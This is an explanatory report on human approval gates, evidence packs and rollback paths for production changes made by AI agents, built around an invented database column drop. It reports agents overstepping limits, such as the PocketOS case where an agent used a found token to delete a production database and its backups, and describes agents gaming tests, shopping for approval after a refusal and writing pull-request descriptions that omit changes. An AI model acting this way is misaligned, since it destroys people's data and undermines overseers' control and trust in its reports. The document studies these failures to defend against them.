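Several texts are relevant to who may approve a change, but they apply to different organisations. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and PCI DSS is the payment card industry's data security standard. The EU Digital Operational Resilience Act governs IT risk in finance, and the Commission's Regulation 2024/1774 adds detailed rules. The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework deal with AI directly.

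| Text | Who has to follow it | Since when | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, revision 5 | US federal agencies and many of their cloud suppliers; voluntary for others | September 2020 | The organisation, which may use a board |
| PCI DSS, version 4 | Businesses that handle payment card data, through contracts | Only version in force since 31 March 2024 | Authorised parties |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act and Regulation 2024/1774 | EU financial firms, by law | 17 January 2025 | A function independent of those that request and implement the change |
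| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, by law | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | People oversee the system, usually without approving each action |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Nobody; it is guidance | January 2026 | A person, for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

None of these texts requires one named individual to approve every change to a production system, so an organisation that adopts this rule is choosing a stricter one than they set.

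NIST comes closest to leaving the matter open. CM-3, its control on approving changes, requires organisations to explicitly consider how each change affects security and privacy. STIGViewer's *Configuration Change Control* lists it for systems with moderate or high security needs, and FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* includes it in the Class C and Class D baselines of the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. NIST's guidance lets a change advisory board approve changes, so a committee's collective decision would meet the control.

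CM-5 covers access to the system. STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* says that organisations should permit only "qualified and authorized individuals" to access systems to initiate changes. An agent is not an individual, so the sensible reading is that both the person who launches it and the credential it uses need authorisation. AC-5 requires organisations to identify which duties they need to separate and to set access rights accordingly. It doesn't specifically prohibit requesters from approving their own changes, so an organisation has to list requesting and approving changes as duties to separate. NIST is planning overlays that adapt these controls to AI, in a project it has renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

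Requirement 6.5.1 of PCI DSS calls for documented approval by authorised parties for every change to a production system within its scope. Again, the policy does not have to name the approver. When people review custom software by hand, requirement 6.2.3.1 requires the reviewer to be someone other than the original author. Read literally, this would let an engineer review code their own agent wrote, because the agent is the author. An organisation would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the requirement is meant to ensure independent review. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery* recommends applying the same controls to agents as to human developers wherever card data is involved.

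The EU's rules for finance are the clearest about independence. Article 17 of the European Commission's regulation requires mechanisms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. Having a second person approve the change isn't enough. A supervisor could reasonably object if both engineers belong to one team that requests, approves and implements the change. The invented shop isn't a financial firm, but a bank that copied its arrangement would have to check whether the database owner's department also carries out the drop.

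The same regulation doesn't require a named approver, but its access rules produce much the same record. Each member of staff must have a unique identity, and the firm must always be able to identify who did what in its systems, including who clicked a button to approve a change. Some smaller firms follow a simplified regime, in which Article 38 (reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*) still requires a procedure for recording, testing and approving changes but doesn't specify the separation of functions.

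Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As Wang notes, deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources for it. Overseeing a system doesn't generally mean approving each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

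These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments effective 27 July moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many production agents will fall outside these duties. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery* notes that coding agents aren't high-risk by default under the Act, though the software they help to write may be. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that tidies a shop's database is unlikely to be.

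Singapore's framework matches the approval gate most closely and has the least legal force. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry, describes it as guidance. IMDA first issued it in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, so the recommendation covers the invented column drop.

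Whether a rule requires a person or only authorisation will matter more as AI reviewers become more common. A company might argue that Copilot is an "authorised party" if the company's change policy says so, but an auditor might not accept this. The argument doesn't work under the AI Act, which assigns oversight to natural persons.

### Delegates, absence and escalation

The organisation should choose a delegate in advance to cover for the named approver during illness or holidays. The delegate should meet the same conditions as the approver, and the organisation should record when the delegation starts and ends. The absent approver shouldn't lend anyone a login, because approvals would then be recorded under the name of someone who didn't make them.

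In a small team, the obvious delegate is often the person who made the request. Suppose the database owner is on holiday and the deputy is the engineer who launched the agent. The request should then go to the next eligible person, even though the deputy can usually approve requests in the owner's absence. If nobody else is eligible, the request can wait, because keeping an unused column while the owner is away does little harm, far less than a bad deletion would.

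Lists of approvers go out of date as people change jobs. The European Commission's regulation requires financial firms to update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. Checking the list of approvers at the same time is an easy way to find people who have moved to another team but can still approve changes to their old system.

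IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no approver is reachable. Unanswered requests should expire, because approving them after a period of silence would make restricted actions automatic whenever people were busiest.

An emergency may justify a shorter approval path, but a second person should still approve the action. The on-call engineer can approve an urgent restart requested by an agent, provided that the engineer didn't launch the agent. The European Commission's regulation requires financial firms to document, re-evaluate, assess and approve emergency changes after implementing them. Ideally, the system's owner does this later review. A later review can't restore deleted data, so an irreversible action needs a very strong reason to use the emergency path, and the invented column drop doesn't have one.

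The escalation route should depend on the reason for escalating. If the approver lacks knowledge, they should consult an expert but keep the decision. If the change affects systems the approver doesn't control, it needs approval from someone with wider authority or from the change advisory board. If the requester disagrees with a refusal, the request can go to the approver's manager, along with the reasons for the refusal.

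A refused request should not go to another approver of the same rank who hasn't seen the refusal. An agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle can easily shop around for approval by rewording its request and resubmitting it within seconds. The gate should detect a repeated request for the same change, show the earlier refusal, and send the request back to the person who refused it unless there is new evidence.

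### Does the approver only take the blame?

Critics often say that named approval gives the organisation someone to blame without giving that person real control. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator, who takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers.

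At many approval gates, the approver didn't choose the agent, set its goal or decide what credentials it should have. *Governance for AI-Assisted Delivery* argues that checking an agent's code is a different task from checking a colleague's, because the agent's code can look right and pass every test yet not do what somebody wanted. If the approver has two minutes and a queue of 40 requests, an investigator can learn very little from their name on the record about why the change went ahead.

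One reply is to make the control real, which is the purpose of the conditions about authority, competence, time and refusal. To check whether this has worked, organisations can follow IMDA's suggestion to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, since very few rejections or very quick answers may indicate that reviewers are approving requests without examining them. These measures are only hints, because a careful approver will also reject very little if the agent mostly makes good requests. Setting a target for rejections would just produce unnecessary ones.

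Another reply is to share the responsibility with everyone else involved. IMDA's framework describes how the accountancy firm PwC Singapore does this for an application that drafts internal reports. A use case owner is responsible for whether the application suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, the developers are responsible for design and monitoring, and the people who use the drafts review them. In the invented shop, the engineer would be responsible for the goal, the architecture review board for letting the agent hold its credential, and the database owner for deciding reasonably on the available evidence. The database owner would not be at fault if somebody had falsified that evidence, or if the gate had released a different command from the one the owner approved.

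If the approver's name were left off the record, the blame would probably fall on the engineer who launched the agent, or on nobody, and the people harmed by the change would find it harder to learn what had happened.

These replies depend on what an organisation does. If it gives approvers the time and the power to refuse, and doesn't punish them for missing what most competent reviewers would also have missed, the criticism is much weaker. If it can't do that for some class of action, approval of those actions is mainly for show, and the organisation should either forbid them or let the agent take them automatically and have a senior manager accept the risk in writing.

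## What the evidence pack must show

The database owner didn't launch the agent and may never have heard of `old_voucher_code` before the request arrives. The evidence pack should show the owner exactly what will change, where, at whose request and under which rule. It should also include the expected effect, the tests behind it and what is still unknown. The unknowns are the easiest to leave out because a request looks stronger without them.

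### The items in the pack

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a minimum bundle of evidence for agent actions that change an outside system. The bundle includes the authority the agent acted under, the policy decision, a reference to the system's earlier state, and the proposed action with its resolved parameters. The paper derives the list from other research and hasn't tested it. The bundle is mainly for later audit, so an approver needs more, especially test results and dependencies.

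The evidence pack must first show the literal command with resolved parameters, meaning the software has replaced every variable with its actual value. The approver then sees the name of the production database rather than a placeholder that could also stand for a test copy. *Approve the action, not the AI agent* (2026), a workflow guide, recommends showing these values with the state before and after the action, because a paraphrase may differ from the call that runs. For the column drop, the before-and-after difference is a list of the table's columns and a count of the values that would be deleted.

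A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Many database commands have no dry-run mode, so the nearest equivalent is to run the command on a recent copy of the database. This shows how long the command locks the table and whether anything inside the database blocks it. The application's tests can then run against the altered copy, and the pack should give the number of skipped tests as well as passes and failures.

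Dependencies are the hardest item to establish. GitHub (2025) reported that on 5 August 2025 it dropped a column that was "no longer in direct use" from a table behind pull requests. Its object-relational mapper, a library that writes database queries for a program, still included the column in some queries, and errors peaked at about 4% of web and API traffic. On 27 August GitHub dropped a column from another table with the same result, and on average 36% of Copilot requests failed. It then temporarily blocked all column drops.

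Similar failures have since involved other parts of a database. In July 2026, a leftover reference to a dropped table stopped people from creating pull requests, and GitHub (2026) promised stronger checks before such changes. Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6360* (2026), a copy of GitHub's status history, describes an August incident in which a migration removed two indexes that application settings still referenced.

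The evidence pack needs both a code search and a query log, which records the queries a database receives. A search of handwritten code can miss queries that a library generates. The log would normally contain those, but it misses any queries that didn't run during the period it covers.

The requester entry names both the agent and the person who launched it. The ledger in Wazuh's *Changes and approvals* records only the agent's run ID, while *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* keeps the whole chain of delegation. IMDA also recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular user.

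*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) logs the original prompt and the model version, including any fine-tuning, for every AI-driven action. These details will rarely change an individual approval, but if a model version turns out to make a particular mistake, the organisation can use them to find every other request that version produced.

The policy decision identifier links to the policy decision record, and the rollback reference links to the rollback path and its latest restore test. The success criteria define which measurements will count as success, and they are set before anyone approves.

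### Independent evidence and the agent's account

The agent's own summary belongs in the pack because it explains the purpose of the change and the assumptions behind it. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent at the automation company Dayos checks logs, identifies a probable cause and writes a summary with a proposed fix, which an engineer must sign off. Such a summary is a good starting point if the engineer can also see the logs.

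An agent's own description of a change cannot be the sole basis for approval, because an agent that has misunderstood the system will repeat the misunderstanding in its description. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. In 406 of them (1.7%), the description matched the code badly. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Reviewers rejected most of the 406 but merged 115. Of 432 fully or partly mismatched descriptions that the researchers classified by hand, 45.4% claimed changes that the code did not contain, and 22.0% left out significant changes. Omissions are worse for an approver, because a change that exists only in the description can't break anything directly.

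The 1.7% is a rough estimate. In a hand-labelled sample, the scoring method found only 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false alarms. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found, more reassuringly, that agents' descriptions generally match their code, with similarity scores slightly higher than those for human pull requests. But a description can score high and still omit the most important line of a change. When Gong and colleagues used a different similarity model to detect misaligned descriptions, more than nine in ten of those it flagged were false alarms.

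Most summaries are probably accurate, which makes the inaccurate ones harder to catch. IMDA warns that people over-trust automated systems, especially ones that have been reliable in the past. An approver who has read 50 accurate summaries has little reason to check the next one.

In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that the agent carry evidence from other systems to the gate. The gate gives each request a random identifier, which the agent takes to the systems that hold the facts, such as the test pipeline. Each system checks one fact, then digitally signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. The agent can't forge an answer because it doesn't have the signing keys, and it can't reuse an old one because the identifier wouldn't match. A small organisation could get much of the same benefit by having the gate fetch the evidence itself.

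Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no measurements of it, and acknowledges that a signature shows who supplied a fact, not whether it is true. Another problem arises when the agent chooses what to ask, because a database's signed answer of "no reads in the last 30 days" can be accurate even if 30 days was the wrong period to check. The organisation should therefore fix the questions for each class of action in advance.

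*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in IT operations, treats signed configuration baselines as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and chat logs or text that users can influence as untrusted. An agent can use untrusted material to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't make a change based on it without an independent check. Otherwise, the agent may accurately copy a supplier's new bank details from an email that a fraudster wrote.

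System logs are independent only if the agent can't edit them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian government and partner agencies, recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and using several monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with those logs. The pack can also label each claim "verified", "unverified" or "contested", the labels *Soei* (2026) proposes for a review screen that its developers haven't yet built.

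### Automated checks come first

Software should check the evidence before a person sees it. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the gate verifies each signature, confirms that each answer belongs to the request, rejects expired answers and looks for missing ones. It then applies the policy, which in one example requires passing tests, at least 80% test coverage and no serious known vulnerabilities. The gate rejects the request if any step fails.

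AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends the same order for changes to agents themselves, so that reviewers never spend time on a change that fails validation. They can then concentrate on questions that software can't settle, and they aren't tempted to excuse a failed test because the rest of the pack looks good. AWS also warns against checkpoints with no stated pass criteria, because approvers without an objective standard decide inconsistently.

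An agent whose action is rejected will often try again. It may fix the fault, but it may also edit the test or rerun an unreliable one until the test passes. The evidence pack should therefore list earlier attempts and why they failed, and the tests should come from a version the agent can't change. After several failures, the gate can notify whoever launched the agent.

An action can pass every check without having been approved. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) gives the example of a production deployment that has an approved ticket, test evidence and a rollback plan but still goes to a person. The documents show that someone has met the prerequisites, but not that an accountable person has accepted the action.

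### Stale and selective packs

A reviewer checking for stale evidence should compare versions before dates. A code search from this morning is out of date if a new release went live at noon, while a row count from yesterday may still be good enough. The most useful comparison is between the release the tests used and the one now in production. *VeriWeave Govern* sends requests with outdated evidence to a person. Restricted actions go to a person anyway, so it is better for the gate to collect their evidence again before sending the request.

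Selective evidence is hard to spot because each item may be true. One sign is a result without its scope, such as "no references found" with no list of the places searched. Another is a test report that lists only the tests that passed. A reviewer should also ask why a log search begins on a particular date, and whether anyone looked for evidence against the change.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) suggests flagging very short or poor descriptions for extra review, and Gong and colleagues suggest looking for empty changes and leftover template phrases. These checks will catch careless requests but not a well-written one that omits something. A fixed list of required items is more reliable, as long as the screen marks an absent item as missing instead of hiding the line.

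### What fits on the first screen

A complete pack can run to thousands of lines, and few approvers will read them all. Conventus Law's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* summarises the framework's advice as keeping approval requests "contextual and digestible". Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* documents a tool that asks operators to approve agent actions and limits the agent's stated reasoning to a fixed length.

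The first screen should show everything that could change the decision, including the unknowns, and link to the material the approver needs to check each line. Full test output can sit behind a link, but any skipped test should appear on the first screen. The agent's complete transcript, if the organisation keeps it, should also sit behind a link, because such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* notes.

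*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) keeps the human-readable summary separate from the evidence and the verification results. The gate should build that summary from the evidence with a fixed template, because if a model writes it, the approver is again relying on a paraphrase.

### The pack for the column drop

This is the first screen of the invented pack, which the gate completed at 14:30 UTC on 6 October 2026:

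| Item | Invented entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Command | `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN old_voucher_code` | Gate |
| Target | Production database `shop-main`; 80 million rows | Database connection |
| Requester | The engineer's user name, through agent `db-cleanup` | Login record |
| Rule and decision | `DB-7`; `dec-58213` | Policy engine |
| Effect | Deletes 6.2 million voucher codes; table goes from 42 columns to 41 | Database |
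| Automated checks | All passed at the first attempt; none skipped | Gate |
| Recent use | No reads or writes in 30 days, from 6 September to 6 October | Query log |
| Unknown | Any use before 6 September; queries saved outside the application code; whether finance uses the column (asked at 14:05, no reply) | Gate |
| Rollback reference | `rb-112` | Rollback register |
| Evidence expires | 7 October, 14:30 UTC | Gate |

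The supporting evidence sits behind it:

| Item | Invented entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Finished in 0.4 seconds on a copy made on 5 October; table locked throughout | Test database |
| Tests | 2,314 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped, on the copy without the column; release 811, as in production | Test pipeline |
| Code search | No mention in the application code at release 811 | Search run by the gate |
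| Query log search | 412 million queries; none named the column or selected every column of `orders` | Database |
| Other dependencies | No view, index or stored procedure uses the column; none of 12 scheduled partner exports includes it | Database and export system |
| Agent | `db-cleanup` version 3.2, with its model version and the engineer's original prompt | Agent platform |
| Agent's account | The column is left over from an old voucher system. Assumes that a column absent from the code is unused | Agent; unverified |
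| Success criteria | Column gone; other 41 columns unchanged; order errors below 0.1% for one hour | Template set by the database owner |

The query log search also looks for queries that select every column, because these would read the voucher codes without naming the column.

### The report that runs every 90 days

Everything in this pack except the agent's account is correct, but the column is still in use. In the invented shop, a saved query in a finance spreadsheet adds up voucher discounts from `old_voucher_code` every 90 days. It last ran on 29 July and will run again on 27 October. The code search could not find the query because it isn't in the application code. The tests didn't include it, and the log search began more than five weeks after the query's last run.

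The miss was likely, because a 30-day window placed at random in a 90-day cycle misses the report two times in three. A 90-day window would catch the report if it always ran on schedule, and a 100-day window would allow for a late run. An annual tax report would need a window of more than a year.

The shop can't search further back, because it deletes its query logs after 30 days. It could instead record the date someone last read each column, which takes far less space than the full log. That would help with future requests, although it wouldn't show use before the recording began.

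For now, the best clue is the line of unknowns. The owner should keep the request on hold until finance replies, and should ask finance, "Does any report use voucher data from past orders?" That is more likely to turn up the report than "Do you use `old_voucher_code`?", which finance may honestly answer with a no because the spreadsheet labels the figures "voucher discounts". Renaming the column for a month would also expose the report this time, because its next run falls within that month, but the same trial starting on 30 July would have missed it.

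### What the gate adds after execution

If the owner approves the request, the gate adds the decision, its time and any comment to the evidence pack. After execution, it adds the command that ran and the database's transaction identifier, which connects the approval to the change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* also includes a record of whether each component that had to enforce the decision did so. The gate then adds the result of the independent check against the success criteria. For this check, *Approve the action, not the AI agent* recommends reading back the changed record and raising an alert if any field other than the approved ones has changed.

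These additions should not overwrite the original pack. Bernstein's tool stores a hash of the whole approval card in the audit log. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the card. An investigator can then establish what the approver saw at the time, which would make it hard for an owner who ignored a warning to claim that it wasn't there.

An hour of monitoring would have detected GitHub's incident of 5 August 2025, which began nine minutes after the column drop started. It would miss the invented shop's problem, because the finance query would fail three weeks after the gate recorded a success. The shop should keep watching for failed queries that name the column and attach any it finds to the evidence pack.

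Harm can appear late, so the pack has to outlast the longest reporting cycle the change might affect, plus time to investigate. Mandatory minimums are a starting point where they apply. PCI DSS requires businesses to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Neither period is long enough if an annual report fails 11 months after a change and the failure takes two more months to trace. The invented shop keeps its packs for two years.

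The pack should contain the results of each search, not just links to them, because the query log will be gone in 30 days. Counts are usually enough, and they avoid storing customers' details in a second place.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it. This is especially relevant to the invented shop because it has told an agent to remove anything no longer used, and old evidence packs may look unused.

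## Proving that the change can be undone

The invented evidence pack includes a rollback reference, `rb-112`, but the reference doesn't prove that anyone could recover the voucher codes. The gate therefore checks the rollback path itself before the request reaches the database owner. The path has to return the system to an acceptable state. That state doesn't have to be identical to the old one, and for some actions it can't be.

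### Four ways to recover

Reverting a configuration means restoring an earlier setting. If an agent sets a shop's delivery charge to zero, an engineer can restore the old charge in seconds. This prevents further losses, but it doesn't recover the delivery charges missed on orders placed in the meantime.

Restoring data means copying it back from a backup. This usually takes longer because there is more to move, and it can only bring back what the backup contains.

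Some effects of an agent's actions leave the organisation's control, and it can then only compensate for them, for example by refunding a payment or sending a correction after a wrong message. A refund may still leave a customer short of money for several days, and if the agent paid the wrong supplier, the organisation has to ask for the money back. If a message disclosed a customer's address, a correction cannot undo the disclosure.

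Fixing forward means leaving the bad change in place and making another change that repairs it. This can be the right choice during an incident, for example when a new version of the shop's software has stored a day of orders in a format that the old version might not be able to read. But the fix hasn't been written when the approver decides on the original change, so nobody can test it or say how long it will take. The approver therefore shouldn't accept a promise to fix forward as a rollback path.

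One action may need several of these methods. If an agent wrongly cancels 500 orders and emails the customers, the shop must restore the order records and send apologies.

### Recovery time and recovery point

Organisations set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the overall time a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers, according to NIST's definition as quoted by Ohio State University. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data the organisation may lose. NIST's *RPO* defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. If a shop's only backup ran at 02:00 and its database fails at 14:00, a restore loses 12 hours of orders. To lose no more than five minutes of orders, the shop would have to copy its changes somewhere safe at least every five minutes.

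The gate compares these targets with measurements. The invented shop tolerates 30 minutes without a working orders database. Its rollback path `rb-112` is a full restore, which took 95 minutes in the latest test, so the plain column drop fails the gate. Strong evidence that nobody uses the column would make a restore less likely to be needed, but no faster. The evidence here is also incomplete, because it misses the finance report.

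The 30 minutes start when the failure starts. If staff take ten minutes to notice it and five more to agree on a restore, 15 minutes are left for the restore.

### What makes a rollback path credible

A rollback path needs a recent restore test. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the hosting company Railway, treats any backup that nobody has restored as unverified. In the guide's drill, an engineer restores the backup into a scratch database, compares the row counts with production and checks some recent rows in the most important tables. The engineer then records how long the restore took and how old the backup was, which are the real recovery time and recovery point. For changes to agents themselves, AWS recommends testing rollback procedures every quarter. A fast-growing database may need more frequent tests, because a restore time measured when it was half its present size is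 too low.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covers a case from October 2026 in which a backup failed. The Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. TV4's programme director acknowledged that the backup system had failed. Editors have to cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Nobody has publicly explained why the backup failed, but a restore test could have exposed the problem while the edit still existed.

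The rollback path also needs an owner who is on duty when the change runs and has the access to reverse it. An organisation that lets its agents work at night shouldn't rely on a database specialist who is off duty then.

The owner needs a measurable trigger for the rollback, such as "more than 0.1% of orders fail for five minutes." A vague trigger like "orders start failing" leaves much more room for argument during an incident, when whoever made the change will often want to try one more fix.

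Finally, the backups must be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach. A replica, a second live copy of a database, doesn't meet this condition even if it runs in another building. Replicas protect against broken machines but also copy mistaken deletions, according to the documentation for Pigsty, a PostgreSQL distribution. A deliberately delayed replica helps only if someone notices the mistake within the delay.

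Version history can disappear in the same way. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that was clearing out a test folder containing links to a developer's working files. The agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files, along with the local Git history that could have restored them. The developer had no remote copy. However, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used the online storage service Dropbox to recover the files an agent had deleted.

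### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. An agent deleted the company's production database and the attached backups on 24 April 2026, the date listed in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, used the token to delete the storage volume where Railway held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and that the newest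 backup PocketOS could recover was three months old.

Railway published its own account a few days later, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab confirms that the company's API, which programs use to send it commands, carried out the deletion immediately. The same deletion made through Railway's website would have waited 48 hours.

The two accounts differ on whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, and writes that this one had access to the customer's whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly justified, because the narrower tokens are limited by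 project or environment and apparently not by operation, so a token for managing the production system's domains might still have been able to delete its volume.

Press reports have also confused the companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes Cursor as a Railway product, but Cursor is a separate company.

When Crane's post spread, the recent data seemed to be gone. PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back. Leib quotes Crane as saying that the restore took 30 minutes once Railway's chief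 executive, Jake Cooper, found out, and Cooper gave the same figure.

Railway had kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as hardware failure, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. PocketOS could not have offered those copies to an approval gate as a rollback path, because Crane didn't know whether Railway could recover anything, had never tested such a restore and had no agreed recovery time. The restore took 30 minutes, but more than 30 hours had already passed, and a recovery time objective covers both the wait and the restore.

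Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. That would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but it may not cover every way of losing a volume. In *Production Data Loss*, a thread on Railway's support forum, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after accidentally replacing a database volume. The reply said that customers must turn on backups themselves and that the 48-hour delay applies to deleted volumes, apparently not to wiped ones. Railway had warned even before the PocketOS incident that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and its newer guide recommends regular copies outside the project.

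To check whether an agent can reach its backups, an organisation should therefore test the credential the agent was given and every other credential it could find, including old tokens in files on the same machine. Backups should sit in a separate account that none of these credentials can open.

### Restoring beside the live database

Even a fast, well-tested restore can do harm if it replaces the live database. Point-in-time recovery starts from a full backup and replays the log of later changes up to a chosen moment. To recover a dropped column, engineers have to stop the replay just before the drop. Arenadata's *Continuous archiving and point-in-time recovery (PITR)* explains that this method restores a whole database cluster, not a part of it. Everything else in the cluster therefore goes back to that moment too.

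Suppose the invented shop drops `old_voucher_code` on 8 October and finds out on 27 October, when the finance report fails. A full restore would bring back the column but erase the records of 19 days of orders. At 4,000 orders a day, that is 76,000 orders that customers have already paid for. PocketOS had this problem after it restored its old backup. Some newer customers were missing from the database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

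Engineers can avoid this by restoring the old database to a separate server while the live one keeps taking orders, then copying across only the missing data. Railway's guide describes this kind of restore, which creates a second database next to the original. The shop in the example would match the voucher codes to the live orders by order number and leave every other column unchanged.

Copying the old values back is simple here because nobody could have written to the column while it didn't exist. It takes more care after a bad update to customers' addresses, because some customers will have corrected their own address in the meantime, and copying every old value back would undo their corrections.

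A side copy protects the newer orders, but in the invented shop it takes 107 minutes, 95 for the restore and 12 to copy the codes, so the plain drop still fails. The method also works only as far back as the backups go. Railway keeps about four weeks of history for point-in-time recovery. If the shop had the same limit and had dropped the column on 30 July, the day after the finance report ran, it would have discovered the loss 89 days later, when no backup still contained the column.

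### The column drop in two stages

The invented shop replaces the failed request with two separate ones. The first renames the column:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
RENAME COLUMN old_voucher_code TO retired_voucher_code;
```

After the rename, all 6.2 million codes stay in the table, but any query that uses the old name fails. To reverse the change, an engineer runs the same command with the names swapped, which takes seconds. In PostgreSQL, a rename changes only the description of the table, so the number of rows hardly matters. However, the rename briefly needs exclusive access to the table. If a long query is already running, the rename waits for it and other queries queue behind the rename, so the command should time out after a few seconds and be retried later.

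The shop's policy forbids any operation that no rule covers, and rule DB-7 covers only drops. So before the agent can make this request, the policy's maintainer has to add a rule that holds renames for approval.

If the rename runs on 8 October, the finance query fails on 27 October with an error that names the missing column. The on-call engineer renames the column back and finance runs the report again. The shop can then keep the column or give finance another source for the figures.

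If nothing had failed, the agent could have requested the drop after 100 days, on 16 January 2027. That wait is longer than the finance report's 90-day cycle but would miss an annual report, so the owner also needs finance's answer. Renaming a column also can't expose everything that uses it. Queries that select every column keep working, and so do PostgreSQL views (saved queries that behave like tables), because a view still refers to the same column after its name changes. The evidence pack includes separate checks for these queries and views.

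Dropping the column later needs its own rollback path. Before requesting the drop, the shop saves the voucher codes and their order numbers in storage that the agent can't reach, then tests adding the column back and refilling it.

| | Full restore (`rb-112`) | Rename back (`rb-113`) | Refill from saved codes (`rb-114`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action it reverses | Immediate drop | Rename | Later drop |
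| Latest test (invented) | 14 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 7 October 2026, to repeat before the drop |
| Measured time | 95 minutes | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Trigger | More than 0.1% of orders fail for five minutes | Any failed query that names the old column | Any failed query that names either column name |
| Within 30 minutes? | No | Yes | Yes |

Renaming the column is a better first step than dropping it, because one quick command brings it back if finance turns out to need it. The shop could instead save the codes in October and drop the column straight away, since a 12-minute refill would also pass the gate, but the refill would make 6.2 million changes to a busy table.

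Renaming the column back also changes production, so under the new rule it would wait for approval like any other rename. A rollback that takes two seconds to run could be delayed by an hour. The owner should therefore approve both commands together, with the second limited to reversing the first.

### Staged rollout and automatic triggers

A staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system first, for example to 1% of customers, and extends it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad change and lets the organisation compare the new version with the old one, which the other 99% are still using.

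Small stages can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 10,000 and the first stage handles 200 orders, the chance of seeing a failure is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The shop would need to watch about 30,000 orders for a 95% chance. Some faults depend on the date rather than the number of orders. For example, watching orders in early October would not reveal a fault in a report that runs on the 27th.

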